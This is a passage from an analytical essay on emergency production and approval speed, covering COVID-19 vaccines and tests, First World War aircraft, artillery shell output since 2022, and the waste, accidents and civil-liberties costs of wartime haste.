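The eight-month estimate looks impossible if it refers to the first authorization, on 11 December. Eight months earlier was 11 April, less than four weeks after the first person received any of these vaccines.

Challenge trials also need preparation. Researchers have to make a pure, well-studied supply of the virus, which can take months, and find a dose that reliably infects people without making them very ill. *Use cases for human challenge trials*, which supported such trials, acknowledged this and called for preparations to start immediately. Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *A Cost/Benefit Analysis of Clinical Trial Designs for COVID-19 Vaccine Candidates*, simulated several kinds of trial. Challenge trials did best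 if researchers could set them up quickly or if the disease was spreading slowly. In most other cases, an adaptive trial, which checks results along the way and can stop early, did better.

Britain later ran three challenge studies, but The Conversation's *Human challenge studies* reports that none of them sped up the vaccines now in use. The government announced funding in October 2020, and researchers infected the first volunteers about five months later, in March 2021. If officials had acted on the proposal in April 2020 and worked at the same pace, the first infections would have come in September, and vaccine tests later still. By then the ordinary trials were only weeks from a result. Challenge trials would therefore probably have saved little time on the first COVID-19 vaccines, unless researchers had prepared much faster or regulators had been willing to authorize a vaccine with less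 safety data. The trials would have been more useful if infections had been rare that autumn.

*Pandemic clinical trials* also argues that the speed of the efficacy results made no difference, because the two-month safety rule determined the date of approval. The evidence mostly supports this. Pfizer had planned to look at its results after 32 cases, but dropped that analysis after discussions with the FDA. By the time it looked, there were 94 cases. If the FDA had asked for only one month of follow-up, Pfizer could probably have applied in late October, so the rule delayed the application by roughly a month.

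The rule also prevented authorization before the presidential election on 3 November, as CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election* reported. This gave both sides reason to suspect political motives. Krause and Gruber answered that a shorter follow-up "could destroy the scientific credibility" of any authorization. Public trust was already low. The share of Americans who told pollsters they would get vaccinated had fallen from about 70 percent in May to about 50 percent in September, and officials remembered the vaccine safety failures of 1955 and 1976. Russia authorized its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before phase 3 trials. The later trial reported good results, but by the middle of 2021 fewer than one in five Russians had received a dose. This only weakly supports the FDA's position, because many Russians distrusted their government anyway.

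Fewer doses would also have been ready if regulators had authorized the vaccine a month earlier, in November. Pfizer had cut its worldwide production target for 2020 from 100 million doses to 50 million, and the United States had only about 6.4 million ready for the first shipments. Earlier authorization would have helped a few million people at most, but it would still have been valuable because the first doses went to nursing homes and hospitals, where they could prevent the most deaths. Spending on factories earlier might have helped more. The government announced Operation Warp Speed four months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and placed its first large orders two months after that.

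The FDA could also have let states delay second doses, as Britain did, to give more people a first dose quickly. Pfizer's trial found 52 percent efficacy between the two doses. At that rate, giving 100 people one dose each would prevent about as much disease as fully protecting 52 people, while giving 50 people two doses each would be equivalent to fully protecting about 47. The 52 percent also understates the benefit of one dose, because it includes the first twelve days, before the vaccine starts to work. But 98 percent of Pfizer's volunteers had received their second dose on schedule, and the FDA kept to the schedule the trials had tested, objecting that nobody knew how long the protection from one dose would last.

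### The 100 Days Mission and the retreat from mRNA

In 2021 the G7 governments endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of the World Health Organization declaring an international emergency (Devex, *The 100 Days Mission has a loooong way to go*). The first American authorization of a COVID-19 vaccine came 316 days after the WHO's declaration in 2020, and Moderna's first volunteer received an injection on day 46. At that pace, a 100-day deadline would leave 54 days for all human testing and regulatory review, which is less than the FDA's two-month follow-up alone.

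To meet the goal, researchers will therefore have to do much of the testing before a pandemic begins. They could take vaccines for each major family of viruses through early trials, so that a new vaccine would be a small change to one they had already studied. Regulators would still have to rely partly on data from the older vaccine, or authorize the new one for a few high-risk groups while trials continued.

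This preparation needs steady funding, which Operation Warp Speed was not designed to provide. *Maintaining Warp Speed* praises the program's central leadership, which could release money quickly, but criticizes the program for being temporary, starting only after the pandemic had begun, and covering a single disease. By January 2026 the 100-day target was still out of reach in many areas, according to the Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission 5th Implementation Report Visual Summary* (2026) found that research funding had fallen for most of the diseases it tracks and that most experimental products were stuck in phase 1. Work on platforms had held up better, but most of its funding came from the United States government.

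In 2025 the US government began to withdraw from mRNA vaccine development. In May HHS canceled Moderna's contract for a bird flu vaccine, to which it had added $590 million in January. In August it began closing 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, though it let a few late-stage contracts finish. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the upper airways. Many scientists replied that the COVID-19 vaccines had greatly reduced severe illness and death even when they did not prevent infection. HHS instead funded vaccines made from whole killed viruses. Manufacturers have to grow the virus to make these, and GAO found that all six Warp Speed vaccines had saved time by avoiding that step.

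The United States could still make an mRNA vaccine quickly. Moderna and Pfizer have factories, data and several years of experience, and the FDA has a tested procedure for authorizing their products. But Moderna's revenue fell from more than $18 billion in 2021 to $1.9 billion in 2025, when it had an operating loss of $3.1 billion, so it is less able to afford spare capacity for an emergency. Other funders have replaced some of the lost American money. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international foundation, agreed to pay up to $54 million toward the final trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine.

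## Emergencies in which production or government stayed slow

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, but the United States took about seven weeks after the virus's genetic sequence was published to get a reliable test to its public health laboratories. The American aircraft program of the First World War was also slow despite the urgency, as was Western production of artillery shells in the first two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. These cases can show what a government needs besides urgency and money, but not how often emergency programs fail, because they were picked for being slow.

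### The first American COVID-19 test

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a Covid-19 test working in its own laboratory by 20 January 2020. The FDA authorized it on 4 February, and the CDC began sending kits to state and local laboratories. Within days, many found that the kit gave positive results on samples containing no virus. CDC researchers later concluded that one of the kit's three main components was contaminated and another was badly designed.

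Hospitals and universities could have filled the gap in testing, but the emergency declaration made the rules for them stricter. The FDA normally let certified laboratories use their own tests without its permission. Once the health secretary declared an emergency, the agency expected them to get an emergency use authorization first. Alex Greninger, a virologist at the University of Washington, emailed his application in February, then learned that he also had to send a copy by post.

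On 26 February officials told public laboratories that they could leave out the component causing most of the trouble. Three days later the FDA let certified laboratories start testing before applying for authorization. South Korea had approved its first commercial test on 4 February, a week after officials met with manufacturers, under an emergency procedure created after its 2015 MERS outbreak. By the end of February the country had tested tens of thousands of people, while the United States had tested a few thousand at most.

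American laboratories had run about a million tests by the end of March, despite shortages of swabs and chemicals. They already had the machines and trained staff, so allowing them to start in early February would probably have saved about three weeks. If infections doubled every four days, they would have multiplied nearly fortyfold over those three weeks.

In February, the FDA's rule kept other laboratories waiting while the only authorized test was faulty. The agency had a reason for its caution, since a bad test can be worse than none. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without reviewing them first, and in May it had to tighten that rule because so many of the tests were inaccurate.

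### American aircraft in 1917 and 1918

When the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917, the Army had about 55 airplanes, none of them fit for combat. The French premier soon asked for 4,500 American planes at the front in 1918. In July Congress voted $640 million for aviation, the largest sum it had ever approved for a single purpose, and the Army planned to build more than 22,000 planes.

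By the armistice in November 1918, American factories had delivered nearly 12,000 planes, mostly trainers. The only American-built combat plane to fight at the front in any numbers was the DH-4, a British-designed two-seat bomber, which flew its first patrol in August 1918. Of the about 2,700 planes the Army sent to its pilots at the front, 667 were American-made and most of the rest were French.

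American companies had no modern combat plane to copy, so the Army sent a mission to Europe to choose some. The sample DH-4 arrived in the summer of 1917 without an engine, and engineers had to adapt it to an American engine, American guns and mass production. Officials ordered 3,000 French SPAD fighters from the Curtiss company and canceled the order within about two months. They then had Curtiss fit the new American engine into the British Bristol Fighter. The engine was too heavy for the plane, and officials abandoned the project after Curtiss had built a few dozen.

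The Liberty engine was a success. Two engineers drew up the basic design in a Washington hotel in less than a week, and factories built more than 13,000 engines before the armistice. Carmakers such as Packard and Ford already knew how to make engines in large numbers, but they knew very little about building airframes from wood and fabric.

A Senate subcommittee reported in August 1918 that the government had given control of the aircraft program to carmakers and other manufacturers who were ignorant of aeronautics. It also criticized the effort to fit foreign planes to the Liberty engine. Charles Evans Hughes, a former Supreme Court justice, investigated separately for the Justice Department and found little outright corruption. He mainly blamed poor organization and a lack of competent direction. The board meant to coordinate production had no power to place orders, and President Woodrow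 Wilson did not put one man in charge of production until the spring of 1918.

These verdicts are fair, but the investigators were judging a program that had run for less than nineteen months. Monthly output of the DH-4 passed 1,000 in October 1918. The next mobilization had also delivered only a small fraction of the planes it would eventually build after nineteen months, when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, even though American factories were already building planes for Britain and France when it began. Much of the contrast between the two wars comes from when the fighting started and stopped.

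### Artillery shells since 2022

Western countries struggled to make enough 155-millimeter shells for Ukraine, even though a shell is much simpler than an airplane. One factory forges and machines a hollow steel body, and another fills it with explosive. In 2022 Ukraine was firing 180,000 to 240,000 shells a month, while EU factories made only 300,000 to 400,000 a year, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026). A year of EU output would have lasted Ukraine five to ten weeks.

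The United States was making about 14,000 shells a month and aimed for 100,000 by October 2025. In March 2026 it was making 36,000, according to a report by the Pentagon's inspector general that Altman (2026) quotes at length in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. Output had therefore doubled about every three years, roughly the pace of American fighter production before the surge of the 1940s. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives monthly figures for the four plants that make the steel bodies:

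| Plant | Planned | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The inspector general identified steel shell bodies as the limiting factor (Army Times, 2026). Something else may also have limited output, because the plants were making about 10,000 more bodies a month than the Army was turning into finished shells.

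The Mesquite plant, which cost the Army $469 million, failed because of an attempt to save time. Its contractor, General Dynamics, proposed to buy production equipment designed for the M107, a shell from 1958, and adapt it to the longer and heavier M795. The equipment was already available, so officials expected adapting it to be faster than ordering new machines. They signed the contract in November 2022 without seeking competing bids, and the company was missing deadlines within seven months. The plant opened in May 2024 but had not made any acceptable shell bodies by March 2026. General Dynamics is replacing the equipment, partly with its own money.

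The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but it won't have enough steel bodies for them. It now plans for the Mesquite plant to make 20,000 a month. If the other three plants all reach their targets, the total will be 91,000. The Army doesn't expect new suppliers to provide another 9,000 until December 2028, which would bring the total to the original goal of 100,000 more than three years late.

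Major General John Reim, who ran the Army's ammunition programs, had earlier told Janes that production of metal parts had caught up and that explosives and propellants were now the main concern. Making more of one part of a shell achieves little if another is still scarce, and planners can easily misjudge which one will run out next.

In March 2023 EU governments promised Ukraine a million artillery rounds within a year. They reached the total in November 2024, eight months late. Borrell (2024), then the EU's foreign policy chief, acknowledged in *Informal Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)* that early deliveries came mostly from existing stockpiles. He said Europe could by then make almost a million shells a year, 40 percent more than before the war. But the German arms company Rheinmetall put the figure at 550,000, according to Militarnyi's *EU Delivers 980,000 Out Of Promised 1 million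 Shells to Ukraine*. The lower figure fits better with the auditors' figure for European production in 2022. Borrell later admitted that the EU had made its promise without knowing its real capacity.

Companies also lacked orders. Borrell pointed out that a factory able to make shells won't make them until somebody buys them, and he urged governments to use joint contracts with room for another €1.5 billion of purchases. Nearly a year later, the EU's new defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, was still complaining that governments were ordering too little. He warned that manufacturers were unlikely to expand without long-term contracts, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU to produce 2 million artillery shells in 2025*.

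Europe eventually sped up shell production. By February 2026 it was making more than two million shells a year, Kubilius said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). Output was five to seven times that of 2022, having doubled roughly every year and a half. The EU had helped pay for the scarcest ingredients. For example, it gave the Norwegian firm Chemring Nobel €66.7 million to more than double its production of explosives, according to the European Commission (2025). Explosives remain a concern, and in October 2026 the EU awarded another €168.2 million for explosives and propellants, with results expected from 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU invests €168 million to slash weapons manufacturing delays by 90%* (2026).

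Russia expanded faster at first because it had kept old factories. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service attributes the growth in 2022 and 2023 mainly to restarting idle capacity, and later growth to heavy investment. It estimates that Russia made about seven million rounds in 2025, including mortar bombs and rockets as well as shells.

### The Pentagon's approach to Ford and General Motors

In 2026 American officials tried to bring carmakers back into weapons production. They had begun talking to the heads of Ford and General Motors before the war with Iran started, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Urges Ford Motor Company to Build Weapons*. By early December, the talks had produced little that soldiers could use.

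In July the Army gave Ford, GM and a smaller firm contracts to develop a new tactical truck. It wants about 600 of them. Ford's contract covers three prototypes based on its pickups, according to NAM's *Ford to Make New Tactical Trucks for the U.S. Army* (2026). CBT News reports that GM, which has had a defense subsidiary since 2017, also has a deal for 10,000 infantry vehicles if the budget is approved, and has agreed to help Lockheed Martin make munitions.

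Talks about drones are at an earlier stage. *Pentagon reportedly in talks with GM, Ford to scale US military* (Betz, 2026) describes preliminary discussions with GM, Ford and the parts maker Magna, in which profit margins are an obstacle. *Uncle Sam Wants GM And Ford To Build Drones* (Chilton, 2026) reports that nobody had signed a deal by 25 November and that neither carmaker would assemble complete drones.

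Many people doubt that the United States could repeat its industrial conversion of the 1940s. In *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back On Its Feet*, Hacker (2025) writes that the industrial conditions behind it are "long gone". The United States now trails China in manufacturing and depends on Chinese parts, even for its weapons. *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition* adds that American arms makers are set up to build small numbers of very advanced weapons, often with a single supplier for each component. According to Business Today, the electronics and software in modern arms also make it harder for a car plant to switch to producing weapons.

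These obstacles explain only part of the slowness. Shells contain little advanced technology, yet the Army missed its target by almost two-thirds. Ukraine's defense ministry says the country can make three million drones a year, while *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base* puts American capacity at 20,000 to 30,000. Ukraine has far less industry than the United States and is under constant attack. It buys many of the parts from China, which supports Hacker's point about supply chains, but its army also needs cheap drones immediately and will accept simple designs.

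The talks with carmakers are also a poor test of whether conversion is still possible, because the government hasn't tried to force it. Ford and GM can keep selling cars, as carmakers did in 1941 until Washington ordered them to stop.

### What the faster programs had

Existing capacity helped wherever people were free to use it. Russia had idle shell factories and American carmakers had engine plants in 1917. American laboratories could have tested for COVID-19 in February 2020, but the FDA's rule prevented them. Changing that rule brought results within weeks, but a rule change could not have given Curtiss a finished fighter design or made the machines at Mesquite work.

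Several of the slow programs also took a technical risk that seemed likely to save time, such as putting the Liberty engine in the Bristol Fighter or adapting old equipment at Mesquite. The Manhattan Project took bigger risks, but Groves funded several methods at once. The Army had no substitute for Mesquite's 30,000 shell bodies a month, and American laboratories had no other authorized test. In 1918, however, the Army could buy French planes instead.

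Firm orders matter most when companies have to pay for new factories themselves, and manufacturers in the 1940s often did not have to. The Pentagon has recently begun offering some missile makers purchase commitments of up to seven years, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*. But in November 2026 government auditors found that the Pentagon still had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to military needs (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

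The importance of clear authority is harder to judge. Hughes blamed divided control for much of the trouble in 1917, yet aircraft output rose rapidly in 1941 and 1942 under agencies that were also fighting each other. Divided control probably does more damage when engineers still have to choose a design than when factories are making more of something they already know how to build.

Early preparation saved time that later spending could not recover. South Korea had its emergency procedure for tests before COVID-19 appeared. Hacker reports that Winchester estimated its work with the Army before the Second World War took a year off the expansion of its rifle production. American planners had expected full mobilization to take eighteen months, but even with such preparation it took two to three years for many weapons.

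## What emergency speed cost in waste, accidents and civil liberties

The fast programs led to losses of money, lives and freedom, but speed did not require all of them. Some spending saved time. Groves built rival uranium plants at the same time, and Operation Warp Speed paid for vaccine doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Other losses came from weak oversight, which let contractors cheat and officials start projects nobody had examined. Governments also used emergencies to justify actions that sped nothing up, such as imprisoning Japanese Americans. To judge any of these losses, it helps to ask how much later the work would have finished without it.

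### Welded ships that cracked

American yards welded Liberty ships because welding was faster than riveting and easier to teach. But in January 1943 the new tanker *Schenectady* split almost in two while tied up in calm water in Oregon. Two months later a sister ship, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two in moderate seas at the entrance to New York harbor, as the British welding institute TWI recounts.

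In a riveted hull, a crack usually stops at the edge of the plate where it began. Welding joins the plates into one continuous piece of steel, so a crack can run across the ship. The cracks started at notches, such as the square corners of cargo hatches, where stress concentrates. The steel also became brittle in the cold and snapped instead of stretching. Standard tests measured how much pull a steel bar could take before it broke, so even honest tests probably wouldn't have exposed this brittleness. Employees of the Carnegie-Illinois steel company admitted in March 1943 that they had faked those tests on plate for ships, according to the newspaper report *U.S. Steel Tests*.

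A board of investigation began work in April 1943. Yards rounded the hatch corners and riveted straps along the hulls to stop cracks from spreading. They modified existing ships this way while continuing to build new ones, and tougher steel came later.

Cracks were common but rarely sank a ship. By April 1946, 972 ships had reported 1,442 cracking incidents, according to the board's figures quoted in Sinclair's *US built merchant ship structural failures* (2008). Of the 4,694 ships the board reviewed, 25 fractured completely across the deck or bottom, and eight of those were lost at sea. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser’s WWII ship quality* reports that structural failures killed 26 people. *Brittle fracture of Liberty Ships*, an entry in a database of engineering failures, says that more than 200 Liberty ships sank or were beyond repair. That figure is hard to reconcile with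 the board's count, and it may include ships with serious cracks that yards later repaired.

A year of testing in 1941 might have revealed the weakness in time. But in 1942 German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them, so a year's delay would have led to the loss of far more than eight ships.

### Port Chicago, factory accidents and Hanford's waste

On 17 July 1944 an explosion destroyed two ammunition ships at Port Chicago, a naval base near San Francisco, and killed 320 people, 202 of them Black sailors. The Navy had assigned only Black enlisted men to load the ships, under white officers, and had given them little training in handling explosives. Officers posted each crew's tonnage and bet on the results. Nobody ever found out what set off the explosion, so there is no proof that competition between the crews caused it.

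Three weeks later, 258 of the surviving loaders refused to go back to work, and the Navy convicted 50 of them of mutiny. It also began training ammunition loaders properly, which it could have done from the start by training one crew while others worked. In 2024 the Navy exonerated the men whose convictions still stood.

About 17,000 Americans a year died in workplace accidents during the war. Nearly as many had died each year just before it, when fewer people were working, so haste cannot account for most of these deaths. Injuries are better evidence of its effect. In manufacturing, disabling injuries per hour worked rose by nearly a third between 1940 and 1943, as factories took on many inexperienced workers. Army flying accidents at home killed roughly another 15,000 people during the war.

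In 1945, Hanford's operators released more radioactive iodine because they dissolved uranium soon after it left the reactor, to get plutonium to Los Alamos sooner. The iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so waiting another 32 days would have cut it to a sixteenth. Most of the radioactive iodine Hanford ever released escaped between 1944 and 1947. A later study of about 3,400 people who had been children nearby found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, although such estimates are uncertain.

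Operators also stored liquid waste in underground steel tanks as a temporary solution. Hanford still has 177 tanks holding more than 50 million gallons, and dozens have probably leaked. The Department of Energy expects the remaining cleanup to cost at least $300 billion, several times the price of the whole Manhattan Project in today's money. Only a small part of this is due to wartime speed. Hanford made plutonium until 1987, so most of the waste dates from after the war, when officials had time to find a better way to store it.

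### Two vaccination campaigns

On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and the US government licensed it within hours. Salk's method killed the virus with formaldehyde, but some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California still contained live virus. These batches caused about 40,000 mild infections, paralyzed roughly 200 people and killed 10. Some of the victims were relatives of the vaccinated children.

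Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had found live virus in Cutter's vaccine samples in 1954, but her superiors did not act on her warning. Several laboratories had tested each batch during the vaccine's trial, but after licensing it, regulators relied mostly on the companies' own records. Officials suspended vaccination in May and resumed it within weeks under stricter testing rules. Polio cases then fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to about 5,500 in 1957. Better testing delayed vaccination by weeks, while waiting a year for more certainty would have left many thousands of people to catch polio.

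In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new swine flu, and scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would vaccinate everyone. About 45 million people received the vaccine between October and December, but the virus never spread beyond the base. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a usually temporary form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. That was about 450 people, some of whom died.

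Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the government, criticized officials for deciding to use the vaccine at the same time as they decided to make it. Manufacturers needed months to produce it anyway. Officials could have stockpiled the doses and waited for signs that the virus was spreading. If it had spread quickly, though, some people would have caught it before their injections took effect.

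### The Truman Committee and the Wright engines

In March 1941, Harry Truman, then a senator, persuaded the Senate to investigate defense contracts, with a first budget of $15,000. His committee began with nine army camps. At one camp, a contractor had doubled its profits by using subcontractors, which its agreement prohibited. At another, the Army had paid for a 17-mile railroad to bring in building materials, but it was not ready in time, so trucks carried them instead. The Army changed how it awarded contracts, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. Moving camp construction to the Army Corps of Engineers saved an estimated $250 million, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*.

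Nobody knows how much the Truman Committee saved in total. An older Senate history page, *The Truman Committee*, puts the savings in the millions, while Time's *Top 10 Congressional Tongue-Lashings* mentions reports of up to $15 billion. Some officials wanted to disband the committee after Pearl Harbor, but it continued through the years of fastest growth in munitions output. Critics accused it of avoiding complaints about racial discrimination by contractors.

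Inspection was harder to fix without losing output, as the committee found at Wright's Lockland engine plant. The Army had given the plant its top inspection rating, which left most of the checking to the company, whose capable chief inspector left soon afterwards. In January 1943 Army inspectors complained to the committee about bad parts, and one recalled being told that in wartime "we couldn't be too choosey". Employees said managers deliberately misplaced the paperwork that identified faulty parts. Wright's parent company denied knowingly selling defective products, and the Justice Department sued Wright and eight of its officers, according to Time's *Truman v. a Giant*.

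The Army lowered the rating and tightened inspection that April. Nearly all re-inspections of spare parts found that about 30 percent were outside the permitted measurements. Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945) reports that the plant completed 2,310 of the 3,500 engines it was supposed to make in April and May. The missing engines would have powered almost 600 twin-engine bombers. According to *Time*, output later fell 85 percent below its March peak before recovering.

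The Army later checked engines made in the three months before the crackdown and found that they had flown an average of 669 hours each and performed satisfactorily. Many imperfect parts had evidently been good enough, and the Navy may have been right to complain that the lost output was out of proportion to the faults. But nobody could have known that in April, because the plant's inspection records were unreliable. Stationing more Army inspectors at Lockland from the beginning would probably have reduced output far less than the sudden crackdown did.

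### A pipeline nobody had studied

In April 1942 James Graham, an adviser to the War Department, sent General Somervell a one-page memo recommending an oil pipeline from Norman Wells, near the Arctic Circle, to a refinery in the Yukon that would supply Alaska. Somervell approved it the same day. There was no estimate of the cost, according to Time's *The Price of Unpreparedness*.

The project, called Canol, had a plausible purpose, since tankers were scarce and Japan attacked Alaska's outlying islands that June. But the main pipeline was designed to carry only 3,000 barrels a day, a hundredth of the capacity of a pipeline then planned from Texas to Illinois. One general said barges could deliver ten times as much fuel for a tenth of the cost. Invention & Technology's *Pipe Dream* describes how the Army dismissed such objections, along with those of the oil company's own executives.

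Graham promised oil by October 1942, but it didn't reach the refinery until April 1944, long after the Japanese threat to Alaska had passed. The Army shut the pipeline a year later. At its peak the project employed more than 14,000 workers and soldiers, although four tankers could have carried all the fuel Alaska needed.

Canol cost $134 million, according to a statement by Kilgore (1944), the senator who led the investigation of the project. About $35 million of that went on pipelines for distributing fuel within the region, which the Truman Committee considered useful. Kilgore accepted that war often requires quick action, but saw "no excuse for wasting weeks of precious time" and then starting without considering the alternatives. A month of study would have added only about 4 percent to the two years the project took, and would probably have stopped it.

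### Pandemic relief and protective equipment

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the American and British governments sent out money quickly to keep people and businesses solvent. Many programs let applicants vouch for their own eligibility. Official estimates of the losses vary in what they measure:

| Spending | Approximate total | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment benefits | $900 billion | $100–135 billion in fraud |
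| US Paycheck Protection Program loans | $800 billion | $64 billion potentially fraudulent |
| US disaster loans and grants to businesses | $400 billion | $136 billion potentially fraudulent |
| All UK pandemic measures | £385 billion | £10.9 billion in fraud and error |
| UK protective equipment | £14.9 billion | almost £10 billion wasted |

The American estimates come from GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025). The Small Business Administration, which ran both loan programs, disputes its own inspector general's estimate of $200 billion in combined fraud. The agency put the figure at $36 billion, according to Open the Books' *Feds Struggled to Claw Back Covid Fraud*. Using the agency's figure lowers total fraud in the three programs from $300–335 billion to $136–171 billion. Courts had convicted more than 2,500 defendants by the end of 2024, but the government has recovered very little of the money.

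Much of this fraud was avoidable. Lardner and McDermott report that, according to the Small Business Administration, 86 percent of the likely fraud in its programs happened in the first nine months, when officials had removed many of the usual checks. Britain had paid out two-thirds of its emergency business loans before it helped banks share data to stop borrowers from taking out more than one. Computers can compare such records quickly, so a matching system prepared before the crisis would have delayed honest applicants very little, though building one during the crisis would have taken longer. By 2026 Congress had enacted only one of ten reforms that GAO proposed in 2022, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags $186B in Improper Payments Across 64 Programs in FY 2025*.

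The British figure of £10.9 billion may be too low because nobody measured some risky areas, as officials acknowledged in the Public Accounts Committee's *Work of the COVID Counter-Fraud Commissioner* (2026). It also leaves out working protective equipment that nobody needed.

HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025) puts fraud involving protective equipment at £324 million, a small fraction of the waste. Officials had forecast a need for 2.15 billion items a month, twice the most that hospitals and care homes requested in any month of the pandemic. They quickly ordered a year's supply at that rate, plus a fifth more in case some orders failed. By 2023 the government held enough gowns for more than eight and a half years. Some equipment sat in shipping containers for up to two years before anyone inspected it, which made it harder to recover money for faulty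 goods.

Buying fast in March and April 2020 was reasonable, because health workers were treating patients without proper protection. Ordering a year's supply at once did not get equipment to them any sooner. Prices reportedly began to fall in June, so ordering in stages would have saved money. It would also have let buyers see how much equipment people were using.

Officials also gave priority to suppliers recommended by ministers, members of parliament and other officials. In *Module 5 Report*, Hallett (2026), the judge who led the public inquiry, found favorable treatment but no corruption by ministers or officials, and attributed much of the waste to poor preparation. HM Treasury found that contracts with these suppliers were no more likely than others to end in dispute, so favoritism probably explains little of the loss, though it damaged public trust.

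### The incarceration of Japanese Americans and martial law in Hawaii

On 19 February 1942 Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders exclude anyone from areas they chose. General John DeWitt used it to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry from California and much of the rest of the West Coast. The first families, on Bainbridge Island in Washington State, had six days to leave. Soldiers took people to racetracks and fairgrounds, and then to ten guarded camps inland. By early August they had removed more than 100,000 people. In all, the government held about 120,000, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens, without charging them with any crime.

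DeWitt claimed there was no time to judge people individually. Yet the FBI had arrested those it considered dangerous soon after Pearl Harbor, and a naval intelligence officer had advised dealing with the rest case by case. The removal of Japanese Americans slowed the war effort by taking experienced farmers off their land and tying up soldiers, trains and building materials.

Hawaii shows that mass removal was unnecessary. It was closer to Japan than the West Coast was and had already been attacked, and more than a third of its people were of Japanese ancestry. The Army detained fewer than 2 percent of them, partly because the islands could not function without their labor.

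The courts acted much more slowly than the Army. In June 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a curfew on Japanese Americans. In December 1944 it voted six to three to uphold Fred Korematsu's conviction for staying in the excluded area. On the same day it ruled that the government could not hold Mitsuye Endo, a citizen whose loyalty officials did not question. The Army had announced the end of the exclusion a day earlier, and the last camp closed in March 1946.

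In 1983 a commission created by Congress found no military necessity for the removal. It blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". That year a federal court overturned Korematsu's conviction because the government had withheld evidence. In 1988 Congress apologized and granted $20,000 to each survivor. About 82,000 people received it, but many others had already died.

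In Hawaii, the governor declared martial law on the day of the Pearl Harbor attack, and the Army closed the civilian courts. Military courts tried tens of thousands of civilians, often within minutes, and convicted nearly all of them. The Army also froze wages and could jail workers who missed work. These labor rules may have helped production a little, but ordinary courts could have handled most of the cases. In 1946 the Supreme Court ruled that the military trials had been unlawful.

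### When a safeguard is worth the delay

Delay also kills people. The Second World War killed more than 25,000 people a day on average, so ending it even a day sooner could have saved far more lives than were lost on the cracked ships and at Port Chicago combined. Nobody can say how much any one factory shortened the war, but the deaths that delay can cause are a good reason to tolerate some risk. They do not justify skipping every check, because many checks take little time.

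Suppose that a vaccine would save *L* lives for each day it is available, and that a safety check would delay it by *d* days. The check has a probability *p* of finding a fault that would otherwise kill *H* people. It saves lives on balance if

*p* × *H* > *d* × *L*

If the vaccine saves 100 lives a day and has a 5 percent chance of a fault that would kill 10,000 people, checking for the fault saves 500 lives on average. If the check delays the vaccine by two weeks, 1,400 people die who would have been saved, so it is better to skip the check. If researchers can shorten the delay to two days by running most of the check while factories make the first doses, only 200 people die because of the delay, and the check is worth doing.

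Several of the best safeguards did not delay the work. Shipyards kept building while investigators studied the cracked ships, and the Truman Committee mostly examined contracts after work had begun. Backing several vaccines at once limited the damage from the contamination at Emergent's plant. Other safeguards take a little time at the start, such as asking a few experts whether a pipeline makes sense.

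These methods protect liberty less well, because a court can release people but cannot give back the years they lost, so governments have to examine the evidence before they detain anyone. An expiry date can at least limit how long a mistake lasts. HM Treasury's report recommends that when ministers order officials to go ahead with a program despite the risk of fraud, the order should lapse after four months unless they renew it. Congress has had to keep renewing the Defense Production Act because it also expires. Hawaii's martial law had no expiry date and continued until October 1944, more than two years after the American victory at Midway had largely removed the danger of invasion.

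## Why peacetime projects take longer, and how much of the delay is procedure

Ford broke ground at Willow Run in the spring of 1941 and finished its first complete bomber there about eighteen months later. Since 1970, federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of most large projects before they build, fund or permit them. The most thorough studies finished in 2024 took a median of 2.2 years, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). If the government funded a plant like Willow Run today and had to do such a study first, the study alone could take longer than Ford took to build the plant and produce a bomber. Several writers argue that much of the delay in American public works comes from procedures like this, and that the country chose to accept it.

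### Vetoes and procedures

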